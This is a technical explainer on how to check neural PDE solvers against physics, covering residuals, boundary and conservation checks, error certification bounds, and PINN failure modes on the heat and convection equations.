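# Testing neural PDE solvers against known physics: equations, boundary conditions and conservation laws

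## What is a neural PDE solver, and what would it mean for one to obey the physics?

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates the rates at which a quantity changes in space and time. Scientists and engineers use PDEs to describe heat, fluids, waves and the atmosphere. Few of these equations have solutions that anyone can write as a formula, so people usually solve them numerically, by dividing space and time into a grid and computing the quantity at each grid point.

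A neural PDE solver is a neural network that outputs approximate solutions of a PDE. Much of its appeal is speed. Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, reported a fluid-flow prediction that took 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a conventional solver. But nothing in an ordinary neural network forces its output to satisfy the equation or conserve energy, so users have to check whether it does.

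### The heat equation on a rod

Take a thin metal rod of length $L$, insulated along its sides, and let $u(t,x)$ be the temperature at time $t$ and at distance $x$ from the left end. The heat equation for the rod is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2},$$

where the constant $D$ sets how fast heat spreads. The right-hand side measures how sharply the temperature profile curves. A point colder than its neighbours warms up, a point hotter than its neighbours cools down, and bumps in the profile flatten out.

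*The Diffusion (aka Heat) Equation*, a set of MIT course notes (Speck, 2011), derives the heat equation from an energy balance, in which the heat in any piece of the body changes only through flow across its surface and through external sources. To get an equation for temperature, Speck adds Fourier's law (heat flows from hot to cold, in proportion to the temperature gradient) and assumes that stored heat is proportional to temperature. Speck stresses, in capitals, that Fourier's law is not a fundamental law of nature. It is a reasonable model in certain circumstances, and this affects what a test of a solver can prove.

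The equation has many solutions. A rod at 20 degrees throughout satisfies it, as do a rod at 50 degrees throughout and one whose temperature rises in a straight line from end to end. To pick out one solution, we need an initial condition, $u(0,x)=g(x)$, and boundary conditions at the two ends. The boundary conditions can prescribe the end temperatures, $u(t,0)=h_0(t)$ and $u(t,L)=h_L(t)$ (Dirichlet conditions), or the heat flow through the ends (Neumann conditions).

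A problem is well-posed if the data always lead to exactly one solution and that solution depends continuously on the data. The rod problem is well-posed with either kind of boundary condition, given reasonably behaved data. Deducing an earlier temperature of the rod from a later one is not well-posed, because diffusion erases fine detail, so a tiny error in the final temperature can produce an enormous error in the inferred starting temperature. Well-posedness matters for testing because if several functions satisfy every requirement on the list, a network can meet them all and still produce the wrong function.

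Two quantities come up in nearly every check. Write $\hat u$ for the network's output. The residual is what is left over when we put $\hat u$ into the equation:

$$r(t,x) = \frac{\partial \hat u}{\partial t} - D\,\frac{\partial^2 \hat u}{\partial x^2}.$$

An exact solution has zero residual everywhere. A conservation law is the statement that the amount of something in a region changes only by flow across its edges and by sources. For the rod with no sources, and in units that absorb the heat capacity,

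$$\frac{d}{dt}\int_0^L u\,dx = q(t,0) - q(t,L), \qquad q = -D\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x},$$

where $q$ is the heat flow to the right. Integrating the residual along the rod gives exactly the amount by which $\hat u$ violates this balance. So a residual of zero everywhere guarantees the balance. The converse fails, because positive and negative residuals can cancel and leave the total heat right with the temperatures wrong.

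### Physics-informed neural networks

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) represents one solution of one problem. Its inputs are the coordinates $t$ and $x$, and its output is the temperature there. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, gave the method its name and its usual form. Since a network is a differentiable formula, software can compute its derivatives with respect to $t$ and $x$ directly, and hence its residual at any point, without a grid. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise a composite loss. For the rod with prescribed end temperatures it reads

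$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L(\theta) ={}& \frac{\lambda_r}{N_r}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r} |r(t_i,x_i)|^2 \\
&+ \frac{\lambda_b}{N_b}\sum_{j=1}^{N_b}\Big(|\hat u(t_j,0)-h_0(t_j)|^2+|\hat u(t_j,L)-h_L(t_j)|^2\Big) \\
&+ \frac{\lambda_0}{N_0}\sum_{k=1}^{N_0} |\hat u(0,x_k)-g(x_k)|^2 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The three lines penalise violations of the equation, the boundary conditions and the initial condition. The sums run over collocation points, the places in space and time where training penalises an error. The loss does not constrain the solution between these points, where one hopes that the smoothness of the network keeps it accurate.

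The weights $\lambda_r$, $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_0$ set how much each kind of violation counts toward the loss. Raissi and colleagues weighted the terms equally. But a residual is a temperature per unit time and a boundary error is a temperature, so even with equal weights, the relative importance of the terms depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

Raissi and colleagues' first example was Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid motion in which a smooth profile steepens into something close to a shock. With 100 initial and boundary points and 10,000 collocation points in the interior, a network of 3,021 parameters trained in about a minute and reached a relative error (the size of the error divided by the size of the solution) of 0.067%. The error varied unevenly with the number of interior points. With the same 100 initial and boundary points, it was 27% at 4,000 interior points,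 0.068% at 7,000 and 0.22% at 8,000. They had no guarantee that training finds the best parameters, but they observed empirically that the method was accurate for well-posed problems with a unique solution, given a large enough network and enough collocation points.

### Neural operators

If the rod's starting temperature changes, the PINN must be trained again. A neural operator avoids this retraining by approximating the solution operator. *Convolutional Neural Operators for robust and accurate learning of PDEs* (Raonić, Molinaro and colleagues, 2023) describes this operator as the map from inputs such as initial and boundary conditions, coefficients and sources to the solution.

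The training data are solved cases. For the rod, one might take a few hundred starting profiles, compute with a conventional solver the profile each becomes a minute later, and train the network to reproduce the second from the first. A new starting profile then costs a single pass through the network. To predict further ahead, users often feed the output back in as the next input, which makes a rollout. Li and colleagues list it as an advantage that the method requires no knowledge of the underlying PDE. The price is that the equation, the boundary conditions and the conservation laws enter only through the examples. (Some variants, called physics-informed neural operators, add the residual to the loss.)

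Three families recur in the literature, and Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, tested one of each:

- The Fourier neural operator splits its input into waves, multiplies the low-frequency ones by learned weights, drops the high-frequency ones and transforms back, with a pointwise operation alongside, over several layers. Each wave spans the whole domain, so distant points can affect each other within a single layer, as *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) explains.
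- DeepONet, introduced in *Learning nonlinear operators via DeepONet based on the universal approximation theorem*, has a branch network that reads the input function and a trunk network that reads the location. The output is $\sum_k b_k\,t_k(x)$, with branch outputs $b_k$ and trunk outputs $t_k$, so every prediction is a mixture of the same fixed set of trunk functions, a point that *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) uses to take its errors apart.
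- The convolutional neural operator applies small local filters, as image networks do, but limits the frequencies at each step so that the result does not hinge on the particular grid.

### Soft and hard constraints

Every term in the PINN loss above is a soft constraint, which training encourages the network to satisfy but may leave partly violated. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues compare this with the stricter problem of fitting the data while keeping the residual exactly zero, which is often very difficult to solve. They point out that even a large training set does not guarantee that a network with soft constraints obeys the governing equations, and that a system that conserves energy only approximately may behave qualitatively differently from the real one.

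A hard constraint holds by construction. Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis, in *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations*, worked this out for boundary conditions in the 1990s. Adapted to a rod of length 1, their recipe is

$$\hat u(t,x) = (1-x)\,h_0(t) + x\,h_1(t) + x(1-x)\,N_\theta(t,x),$$

where $N_\theta$ is the network and $h_1$ is the prescribed temperature at $x=1$. At both ends the factor $x(1-x)$ vanishes, so the end temperatures are exactly right for any parameters, even before training starts. Current designs keep the idea. *Reliability-Aware Hard--Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Learning* (2026) adds a function that matches the boundary values to a network multiplied by a mask that is zero on the boundary.

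Most solvers of this kind combine hard constraints with penalties. *Adaptive Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (2026) imposes prescribed boundary values as hard constraints and uses penalties for the equation, the prescribed fluxes and the initial condition. The review *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025) recommends considering hard constraints first, but notes that they are difficult to implement in some cases, including for the PDE in an ordinary PINN.

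If the boundary values are hard constraints, a boundary-value test can only catch programming mistakes. A perfect score on it is no evidence that the temperatures in the middle of the rod are correct.

### Verification and validation

Computational scientists traditionally distinguish verification, which checks whether a solver solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether those are the correct equations (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025, *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*). For the rod, verification compares $\hat u$ with the heat equation and its side conditions. Validation compares $\hat u$ with temperatures measured on a real rod, where the conductivity may vary with temperature or the insulation may leak. A network could solve the heat equation perfectly and still fail validation, because the equation assumes Fourier's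 law, which is only a model of how heat flows.

A standard way to verify a solver is the method of manufactured solutions. The tester picks a convenient function, adds the source term that makes it an exact solution of the equation, and checks that the solver recovers it. With a conventional solver, the error should also shrink at a known rate as the grid gets finer, so a slower rate can expose a bug. Neural networks generally have no known rate. Jakeman and colleagues say people currently verify the accuracy of machine-learning solvers only by scoring them on held-out test data. They consider this insufficient because it does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model.

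The literature uses "verification" and "validation" loosely. Raissi and colleagues say they "validated" a prediction error when they compare their network with a numerical solution. Naujoks, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *PINNfluence*, describe checking a PINN against a specialist's expectations about the flow as validation. Machine-learning practitioners also use "validation sets" and "cross-validation" to estimate accuracy on data like the training data. From here on, verification means any check against the equations, their side conditions or their known consequences, including comparison with a numerical solution. Validation means comparison with measurements of the real system, for a stated purpose.

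### Four claims behind "it obeys the physics"

Someone who says that a neural solver obeys the physics may mean any of the following:

- The output matches a reference solution, whether exact, numerical or measured.
- The output satisfies the equation, meaning that the residual is small throughout the domain and not only at the collocation points.
- The output satisfies the side conditions and balances: the initial condition, the boundary conditions and the conservation laws.
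- The output depends on its inputs as the physics requires. Warming the left end of the rod should never cool any part of it, and should leave earlier temperatures alone.

An exact solution of a well-posed problem satisfies all of these conditions, but an approximate one can satisfy some and violate others. The rod provides a simple example. Suppose it has length 1 and $D=1$, with both ends kept at zero and the initial state $g(x)=\sin \pi x$. The exact solution is $e^{-\pi^2 t}\sin \pi x$, a single hump that decays toward zero.

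The output $\hat u = 0$ describes a rod that is cold from the start. Its residual is zero everywhere, it satisfies both boundary conditions, and it satisfies the heat balance because there is no heat and none flows. It is completely wrong as a solution, but the only test it fails is the initial condition.

The opposite failure is an output that is close to the exact solution but badly violates the equation. Adding a fine ripple to the exact solution gives an example, $\hat u = e^{-\pi^2 t}\sin \pi x + 0.001\sin(1000\pi x)$. The error is never more than a thousandth of the initial peak, too small to see on a plot, and the boundary conditions are met exactly. But differentiating the ripple twice multiplies it by about ten million, so the residual reaches roughly 9,900, a thousand times the fastest rate of temperature change in the true solution. Local heat flow computed from this output would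 be badly wrong.

A trained network can also conserve a total more accurately while solving the equation less accurately. *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Baez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary PINN with one that conserves a total by construction. At each time, the second PINN adds up its output over a grid and shifts every value by the same amount so that the sum equals its known value. On the two-dimensional advection equation, which carries a pattern along without changing its shape, the ordinary PINN had a relative solution error of 1.6% and an absolute conservation error of 1.17. The shifted version cut the conservation error to about 0.000005, but its solution error rose to 8%. On the other four test equations, enforcing the same total also reduced the solution error, though sometimes only slightly. So enforcing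 conservation often improves accuracy, but checking that a total is conserved does not replace comparing the output with a reference solution.

Unlike the other standards, correct dependence on inputs cannot be checked from a single output. A solver that returned $e^{-\pi^2 t}\sin \pi x$ whatever starting temperature it received would meet every other standard perfectly on the test problem above. Real neural operators can show a milder version of this failure. In benchmarks by Raonić and colleagues, a DeepONet predicting the transport of smooth patterns had a median error of 1.14% on test cases resembling its training data and 157% on cases from a different distribution. The error of their own convolutional operator rose only from 0.24% to 0.46%. The correct dependence here is simple, since shifting the starting pattern shifts the solution with it, but the DeepONet's low error on familiar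 cases did not reveal that it had failed to learn this.

One cannot run that experiment directly on a PINN, because its only inputs are coordinates and the boundary data are fixed during training. Naujoks and colleagues note that predictions alone do not show how training data or boundary conditions influence them, so they use influence functions. These estimate, without retraining the network, how a prediction would change if a training point were added or removed.

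## What does a small residual prove about the solution?

We can compute a residual without knowing the exact solution, which makes it a convenient score for a neural solver. But users care about the error, the difference between the network's output and the exact solution. The cold rod and the rippled rod above showed that either quantity can be tiny while the other is large. To estimate the error from the residual, we also need to know how much a disturbance to the equation changes its solution.

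### The error solves an equation of its own

Let $u$ be the exact temperature of the rod, $\hat u$ the network's output and $e=\hat u-u$ the error. The exact solution satisfies the heat equation, and the output satisfies it up to the residual $r$. Because the equation is linear, subtracting one from the other gives

$$\frac{\partial e}{\partial t} = D\,\frac{\partial^2 e}{\partial x^2} + r.$$

At the ends of the rod, $e$ equals the network's boundary error, and at time zero it equals the initial error. So $e$ behaves like the temperature of a second, imaginary rod. The residual heats or cools this rod from inside, the boundary errors set its end temperatures, and the initial error sets its starting temperature. We can compute all three without knowing $u$. We still need to work out how hot or cold such a rod can get.

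It can get no further from zero than the largest boundary or initial error, plus the largest residual times the elapsed time $T$. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, prove this as a special case of a bound for equations of the heat type. Many other equations have bounds of the same form, which Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, write as

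$$\|\hat u-u\| \;\le\; C_r\,\varepsilon_r + C_b\,\delta_b + C_0\,\delta_0 .$$

Here $\varepsilon_r$, $\delta_b$ and $\delta_0$ are upper limits on the residual, the boundary error and the initial error. $C_r$, $C_b$ and $C_0$ are stability constants, which for a linear equation depend on the equation and the domain but not on the network. They also make the units match. For the rod, $C_b=C_0=1$ and $C_r=T$. Since $T$ is a time, multiplying by it converts a residual in degrees per second into an error in degrees.

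For the cold rod, the residual and boundary error are zero and the initial error is 1, so the bound is 1, which equals the largest error. For the rippled rod, the residual of 9,900 gives a bound of about 9,900 over one unit of time, which is correct but too large to be useful because the true error is 0.001. If the constants in the bound are moderate, a small residual together with small boundary and initial errors proves that the solution's error is small, but the error can also be small when the residual is large.

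### Two equations with very different constants

The steady temperature $u$ of a rod with an internal heat source $f$ and prescribed end temperatures satisfies $-u''=f$ on $(0,1)$. The error $e$ in an approximate solution satisfies $-e''=r$, where $r$ is the residual. Hsiang and colleagues bound the error by comparing it with the parabola $\varphi(x)=x(1-x)/2$, which is zero at both ends, satisfies $-\varphi''=1$, and has a maximum of $1/8$ at the midpoint.

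Suppose the residual is never larger than $\varepsilon_r$ and the boundary error never larger than $\delta_b$, and let $w=\delta_b+\varepsilon_r\varphi-e$. At both ends $w\ge 0$. In between, $-w''=\varepsilon_r-r\ge 0$, so the graph of $w$ never bends upward, and a curve like that cannot dip below zero between two non-negative ends. Hence $e\le\delta_b+\varepsilon_r\varphi$. The same argument with $-e$ in place of $e$ gives the other side, and so

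$$\max|e| \;\le\; \delta_b+\tfrac18\,\varepsilon_r .$$

The constant can't be any smaller, because a constant residual with equal errors at both ends reaches the bound exactly. This equation is a favorable case, since the residual adds at most one eighth of its size to the error.

The equation $u'=10u$ over one unit of time is much less forgiving. Its error satisfies $e'=10e+r$. If the network starts from the right value and has a constant residual $\varepsilon$, then

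$$e(1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{10}-1}{10}\approx 2{,}200\,\varepsilon$$

A residual of 0.001 becomes an error of 2.2. The equation amplifies an initial error even more, multiplying it by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Whether this matters depends on how much the solution itself grows. A solution of $u'=10u$ that starts at 1 also grows to about 22,000, so an error of 2.2 is only 0.01% of it. The amplification is much more serious in chaotic systems, where errors grow exponentially but the solution stays the same size.

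Flipping the sign gives $u'=-10u$, which damps errors, so a constant residual $\varepsilon$ leads to an error of at most $0.1\,\varepsilon$. But the general bound that Mukherjee and colleagues prove for ordinary differential equations (ODEs, which involve only time) has the same factor for both equations, $(e^{LT}-1)/L\approx 2{,}200$, because both have $L=10$. Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the rate of change can differ between two states, relative to the distance between them.

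Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, avoid this by using a one-sided constant, which measures only how fast two solutions can move apart and is negative when they must approach each other. In one of their test systems, a point spirals outward while circling quickly. The circling raises the Lipschitz constant but does not push solutions apart. At the final time, the true error was 0.039. For the same residual, the one-sided bound was 0.060 and the Lipschitz bound was 22.7. They also derive a lower bound, here 0.033, so the error provably lies between 0.033 and 0.060. Their method covers only ODEs, and it needs a region known to contain both the exact and the approximate trajectory, because the constants hold only there.

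### Average or worst-case residual

A norm measures the size of a function with a single number. The uniform norm is the largest absolute value, and the $L^2$ norm on a domain of size 1 is the root-mean-square value. A typical PINN loss contains squared residuals, so it approximately measures the residual's $L^2$ norm, but the bound with the constant $1/8$ requires the uniform norm.

The choice of norm can greatly change the error bound. Suppose that in the steady problem $-u''=f$ the boundary values are exact and the residual is 100 on an interval of width 0.0001 in the middle of the rod, and zero elsewhere. The uniform bound allows an error of $100/8=12.5$. The root-mean-square residual is 1 and its stability constant is $1/\pi^2$, so the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.10. The actual error peaks at about 0.0025. A narrow spike in the residual has little effect on the solution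 of this equation, and both bounds overstate that effect, the uniform bound by far more.

In *A Posteriori Certification of PDE Approximations with Particular Application to Neural Networks*, Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025) point out that the $L^2$ residual need not rise and fall with the error in the problem's natural norm, and they use a norm that fits the equation better. For the steady rod, the natural norm of the error is the root-mean-square error in the slope of the temperature, and hence in the heat flow. The matching measure of the residual is its dual norm. This is the largest value that the integral of the residual times a test function can take over the rod, where the test functions vanish at the ends and have slopes of root-mean-square size 1. Narrow spikes and fine ripples in the residual mostly average out in this integral.

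With the dual norm, the bound works in both directions:

$$c\,\|r\|_{*} \;\le\; \|\hat u-u\| \;\le\; C\,\|r\|_{*},$$

where $\|r\|_*$ is the dual norm of the residual and $c$ and $C$ depend on the equation. For the steady rod with exact boundary values both constants are 1, so the dual norm equals the slope error. If we add the fine ripple from the earlier example to the exact steady temperature, the residual again peaks near 9,900, but its dual norm is 2.2, which is exactly the root-mean-square error in the slope.

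There are infinitely many test functions, and finding the worst one means solving another PDE. Ernst and colleagues solve it on simpler shapes, using one that encloses the real domain for the upper bound and one that fits inside it for the lower bound. From the network, they need only its values at chosen points, but they also need the constants $c$ and $C$. In practice, they replace the infinite set of test functions with a large finite one.

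The worst-case residual has so far given error bounds that are too pessimistic, but in some problems it gives no finite bound at all. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, studies Lyapunov equations, whose solutions are energy-like functions that engineers use to prove that a system settles to rest. In these equations, the error at a point is the total residual accumulated as the system approaches rest over infinite time. For any chosen limit, Liu constructs a residual that stays below it everywhere and vanishes at the rest point, but fades so slowly along the way that the total is infinite.

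The remedy is to measure the residual relative to the equation's source term, which also vanishes at rest. If the residual is at most 1% of that term everywhere, Liu proves that the error is at most 1% of the true solution at every point. A similar result for the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation of optimal control guarantees that, with a 1% relative residual, the controller built from the network keeps the cost function within about 2% of its minimum.

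### When the residual occurs

In a problem that evolves in time, the same residual can matter more or less depending on when it occurs. For $u'=10u$ with an exact initial value, the error is

$$e(t)=\int_0^t e^{10(t-s)}\,r(s)\,ds ,$$

so a residual at time $s$ has the remaining time $t-s$ in which to grow. Over one unit of time, a constant residual during the first tenth contributes about 8,100 times as much to the final error as the same residual during the last tenth. A time-averaged residual would be identical in the two cases.

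Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CI-PINN*, state the corresponding estimate for a broad class of evolution equations with exact boundary values:

$$\|e(t)\|^2 \;\le\; e^{(\alpha+1)t}\,\|e(0)\|^2+\int_0^t e^{(\alpha+1)(t-s)}\,\|r(s)\|^2\,ds ,$$

where the norms are $L^2$ norms over space and $\alpha\ge 0$ limits how fast the equation can drive solutions apart. They illustrate it with the Allen–Cahn equation, a model of how two phases of a material separate. An ordinary PINN, trained on a grid of 20 times and 256 positions, had a sharp peak in its residual near the start. Its relative error then rose quickly and stayed large, even though the residual fell at later times. Feng and colleagues call this consistent with the estimate. A single example cannot show that the early peak caused the later error, but it does show that a low residual late in the run is no guarantee of accuracy at that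 time.

For the heated rod, early residuals matter less than recent ones. With length 1, $D=1$ and exact end temperatures, a disturbance loses more than 99.99% of its size within one unit of time, so the current error depends almost entirely on recent residuals. The estimate above cannot reflect this decay because $\alpha+1$ is always positive. It is still valid for the rod, but it is looser than necessary.

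### How to certify a trained network

These bounds become a practical test when someone computes every term for a particular trained network. This is a posteriori certification: a guaranteed limit on the error, calculated after training and without the exact solution. Mukherjee and colleagues and Hsiang and colleagues both do it in three steps:

1. Find an upper limit on the residual that holds at every point of the domain.
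2. Find similar limits on the boundary and initial errors.
3. Put these limits into a stability estimate for the equation.

In their experiments they also compare the result with a reference solution, but only to see how tight the bound is.

Certification differs from ordinary testing in the first step. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) proves that finitely many sampled residuals, however small, cannot by themselves guarantee the solution's value at any other point.

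To cover every point, the software divides the domain into small cells and calculates with intervals instead of single numbers. For example, if a neuron computes $\tanh(2x-1)$ and a cell runs from $x=0.50$ to $x=0.51$, the input to the tanh lies in $[0,\,0.02]$, and so does the output. By the chain rule, the first derivative lies in $[1.999,\,2]$ and the second in $[-0.16,\,0]$. Passing such intervals through all the layers gives an interval that contains the residual everywhere in the cell. The largest absolute value in any cell's interval bounds the size of the residual over the whole domain.

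Interval arithmetic gives bounds that always hold but are often wider than necessary, because it ignores how quantities depend on each other. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, for example, it bounds $x-x$ between $-1$ and 1, even though $x-x$ is always 0. Smaller cells tighten the bounds. Hsiang and colleagues also track each quantity's slope across a cell, so that opposite slopes can cancel.

There are two other ways to take the first step. The program dReal, which Mukherjee and colleagues use for their ODE example, searches the domain for a point that violates a proposed limit. Alternatively, one can sample the residual and add the most it could change between neighbouring samples. This requires a proven limit on how steep the residual can be, which is hard to get for deep networks.

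### How tight the bounds are

Mukherjee and colleagues certified small networks, each trained to represent one solution, while Hsiang and colleagues certified Fourier neural operators, each with one input function held fixed. The last column below gives the guaranteed error divided by the error each group measured against a reference solution.

| Equation | Source | Guaranteed error | Reference error | Ratio |
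|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 1D | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.00345 | 0.00266 | 1.3 |
| Linear elasticity, 2D | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.0155 | 0.0106 | 1.5 |
| Wave, 1D | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.000465 | 0.000251 | 1.9 |
| Allen–Cahn, 1D | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.0409 | 0.0219 | 1.9 |
| Poisson, 2D | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.00403 | 0.00180 | 2.2 |
| Van der Pol (ODE), stiffest case | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.232 | 0.00122 | 190 |
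| Poisson, 1D | Hsiang and colleagues | 0.0162 | 0.00311 | 5.2 |
| Poisson, 2D | Hsiang and colleagues | 0.372 | 0.00491 | 76 |
| Burgers | Hsiang and colleagues | 1.02 | 0.00237 | 430 |
| Helmholtz, near resonance | Hsiang and colleagues | 18.0 | 0.000699 | 26,000 |

(Poisson's equation in one dimension is the steady rod problem above. For the heat equation, Mukherjee and colleagues describe the reference error as a worst-case value in one place and an $L^2$ value in another, so the ratio of 1.3 may not compare like with like.)

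The results are loose mainly because the stability estimate has to allow for the most damaging residual of a given size. The first step, measuring the size of the residual, contributes little, since Hsiang and colleagues determined the size of every residual to within 0.004.

One test used the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady vibrations, set just below a resonance, where a residual of one particular wavelength produces an error 50 times as large. The $L^2$ residual was 0.118, so the bound on the $L^2$ error was 5.9, but the actual error was 0.00028. The part of the residual at the resonant wavelength must therefore have been smaller than 0.000006. The bound was far too large because it depends only on the total size of the residual, not on how much of it is at that wavelength.

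The two results for Poisson's equation in 2D use the same stability constant, $1/8$, but the largest residual is about 18 times the largest error in one case and 600 times in the other, which is the neural operator's. For an error shaped like a wave, this ratio grows with the square of the number of ripples across the domain. So the neural operator's error is probably a finer ripple, like the one on the rod, which would explain why the bound overstates it more.

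### Where the method stops

Each equation needs its own stability estimate, and sometimes there is no equation to start from. Hsiang and colleagues also applied their interval method to a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. They proved that its six-hour forecast for California nowhere exceeded 47.24 °C; the highest value at a grid point was 47.19 °C. This bounds the model's prediction but does not establish that the prediction obeys the physics. They could not certify a residual because the forecasting task has no known closed-form PDE.

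Where an estimate exists, its constant may be too large to be useful. Mukherjee and colleagues note that a Lipschitz constant of 5 over two units of time gives a factor of $e^{10}$, which they call practically useless. For the Van der Pol oscillator, they therefore split the time span into short intervals and recalculated the constants on each. Even so, the guaranteed error bound grew from 0.017 to 0.232 as they made the problem stiffer, while the error measured against a reference solution stayed at about 0.001 or below.

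A small residual proves less about the solution when the equation is chaotic. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos in space and time, the estimate in Hsiang and colleagues multiplies an initial error by at least $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million, within 0.8 units of time. They did not try to bound the solution error and certified only the residual, over a rollout of 25 steps. This still exposed a failure of the model. The residual jumped from about 10 to about 100,000 around steps 9 to 11, and the certified intervals stayed narrow throughout, so the jump was not an artifact of the certification.

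Bounding the error is harder for nonlinear equations, because subtracting the exact equation from the approximate one no longer gives the same equation for the error. For Burgers' equation, errors can grow wherever the velocity falls from left to right. Hsiang and colleagues bound this growth using the known slope of the network's output and allow for the damping effect of viscosity, so the stability factor depends on the particular prediction. In their test, this factor allowed an initial error to grow about 105 times, which explains much of the ratio of 430 in the table.

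The amount of computation required limits the method to low dimensions. Hsiang and colleagues used about 268 million cells for Poisson's equation in 2D, which took nine minutes on a high-end graphics processor. The same resolution in 3D would need more than four trillion cells. Mukherjee and colleagues needed 45 minutes to bound the residual for a 2D Poisson problem. They state the heat equation for any number of dimensions but report certified results only for one.

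Anwer and colleagues convert the network's output to values on a finite-element mesh, the kind of grid that engineering software uses. For a linear problem, they can then calculate the exact difference from the finite-element solution, and they bound the remaining gap to the true solution separately. Correcting the output by this full difference gives the finite-element solution, which a conventional solver could have computed directly. They claim no advantage from certifying a network for a single linear problem, but see a benefit when one network supplies approximate solutions for many loads, shapes or parameter values.

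Hsiang and colleagues' certificates require an input function known at every point, so with gridded measurements they apply to one chosen way of filling the gaps. They also don't fully account for the computer's rounding errors, which the paper leaves to future work. This omission is reasonable for engineering, where rounding is tiny compared with the errors in the table, but not for a mathematical proof.

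### Neural solutions as the start of a proof

Mathematicians use the same reasoning to prove that solutions with unusual properties exist. One long-standing question is whether a smooth fluid flow can blow up, meaning that its gradients become infinitely steep in a finite time. Many candidate blow-ups are self-similar, meaning that they keep the same shape while shrinking and intensifying. In suitably rescaled coordinates the shape does not change, so mathematicians look for a fixed profile that solves a rescaled equation.

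A computer-assisted proof starts from an approximate profile and a rigorous bound on its residual. A stability argument then shows that an exact solution exists and stays close to the profile, whereas the bounds above assume that one exists. The argument works only if perturbations of the profile decay strongly enough to outweigh the residual and the nonlinear terms, which is why the profile's precision matters.

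Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, used PINNs to find such profiles for several fluid equations. Ordinary PINNs had reached errors of around $10^{-3}$, too large for a proof. With specially designed networks and a more precise optimiser, they reduced the largest residual to about $10^{-13}$ for two profiles of a simplified one-dimensional model, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. They describe this as precise enough for a computer-assisted proof, and say a rigorous proof for one of the two is in preparation. However, they took the largest residual over a dense grid of points, so it is not yet a rigorous bound.

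Wang and colleagues recall that a PINN was the first to find the blow-up profile for a fluid in a cylinder, and that Chen and Hou later proved this blow-up with computer assistance. But according to *Singularity Formation* (2026), the completed proof used a profile from a conventional computation, not the network's. That computation followed the rescaled equations in time until the solution settled.

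Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, do start from a neural solution. They trained a PINN to find a blow-up profile for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in unbounded space. They then converted its output into piecewise polynomials, which are easier to bound than a network, and used interval arithmetic that also encloses the rounding errors. This gave rigorous limits on the residual of order $10^{-5}$ in the $L^2$ norm and $10^{-3}$ in the uniform norm. (Concurrent work obtained blow-up for the same equations by another route, which Ganeshram and colleagues describe as almost entirely developed by large language models.)

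Their stability argument was unfinished in September 2026, but they had reduced it to a large but finite list of estimates for a computer to check. In their calculations, perturbations died out in most of the domain, but two regions of slow flow needed separate treatment. If the remaining checks leave enough margin, they will prove that an exact blow-up exists close to the network's profile.

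## Why can a network reach a low loss and still be wrong?

A wave that travels to the right at constant speed $\beta$ around a ring of length $2\pi$ obeys the convection equation

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+\beta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=0,\qquad u(0,x)=\sin x .$$

The periodic boundary condition requires $u$ to have the same value at $x=0$ and $x=2\pi$, because these are the same point on the ring. The exact solution is $\sin(x-\beta t)$, the starting wave shifted by $\beta t$.

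Multiplying this solution by a function of time gives $\hat u=\varphi(t)\sin(x-\beta t)$. The residual is then $\varphi'(t)\sin(x-\beta t)$, which is zero wherever $\varphi$ is flat. Suppose a PINN's collocation points lie at times 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. Suppose also that $\varphi$ stays at 1 briefly, falls smoothly to 0 before $t=0.01$, and remains there. The initial condition holds, the values at the two edges match, and the residual is zero at every collocation point. Every term of the loss is therefore zero, even though the predicted wave vanishes almost immediately.

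The violation occurs between the first two collocation times. Since $\varphi$ drops by 1 within 0.01, the mean squared residual over one unit of time is at least 50. A grid ten times finer would not rule this out, because $\varphi$ could fall ten times faster. But the faster drop would raise the true mean squared residual to at least 500, and a smooth network has more trouble producing it.

### The failure at β = 50

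A trained network won't necessarily find that particular function, but real networks do fail to reproduce the wave. In the best-known case, published in 2021, Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained small PINNs on this problem, with at least ten random starts for each speed. The average relative error was 1% at $\beta=10$, 75% at $\beta=20$ and 96% at $\beta=40$.

Later work mostly uses $\beta=50$, which sends the wave around the ring about eight times per unit of time. In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained PINNs for this case on a grid of 10,201 points and got an average loss of 0.013 but a relative error of 76%. In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) describe the typical output as zero over most of the domain.

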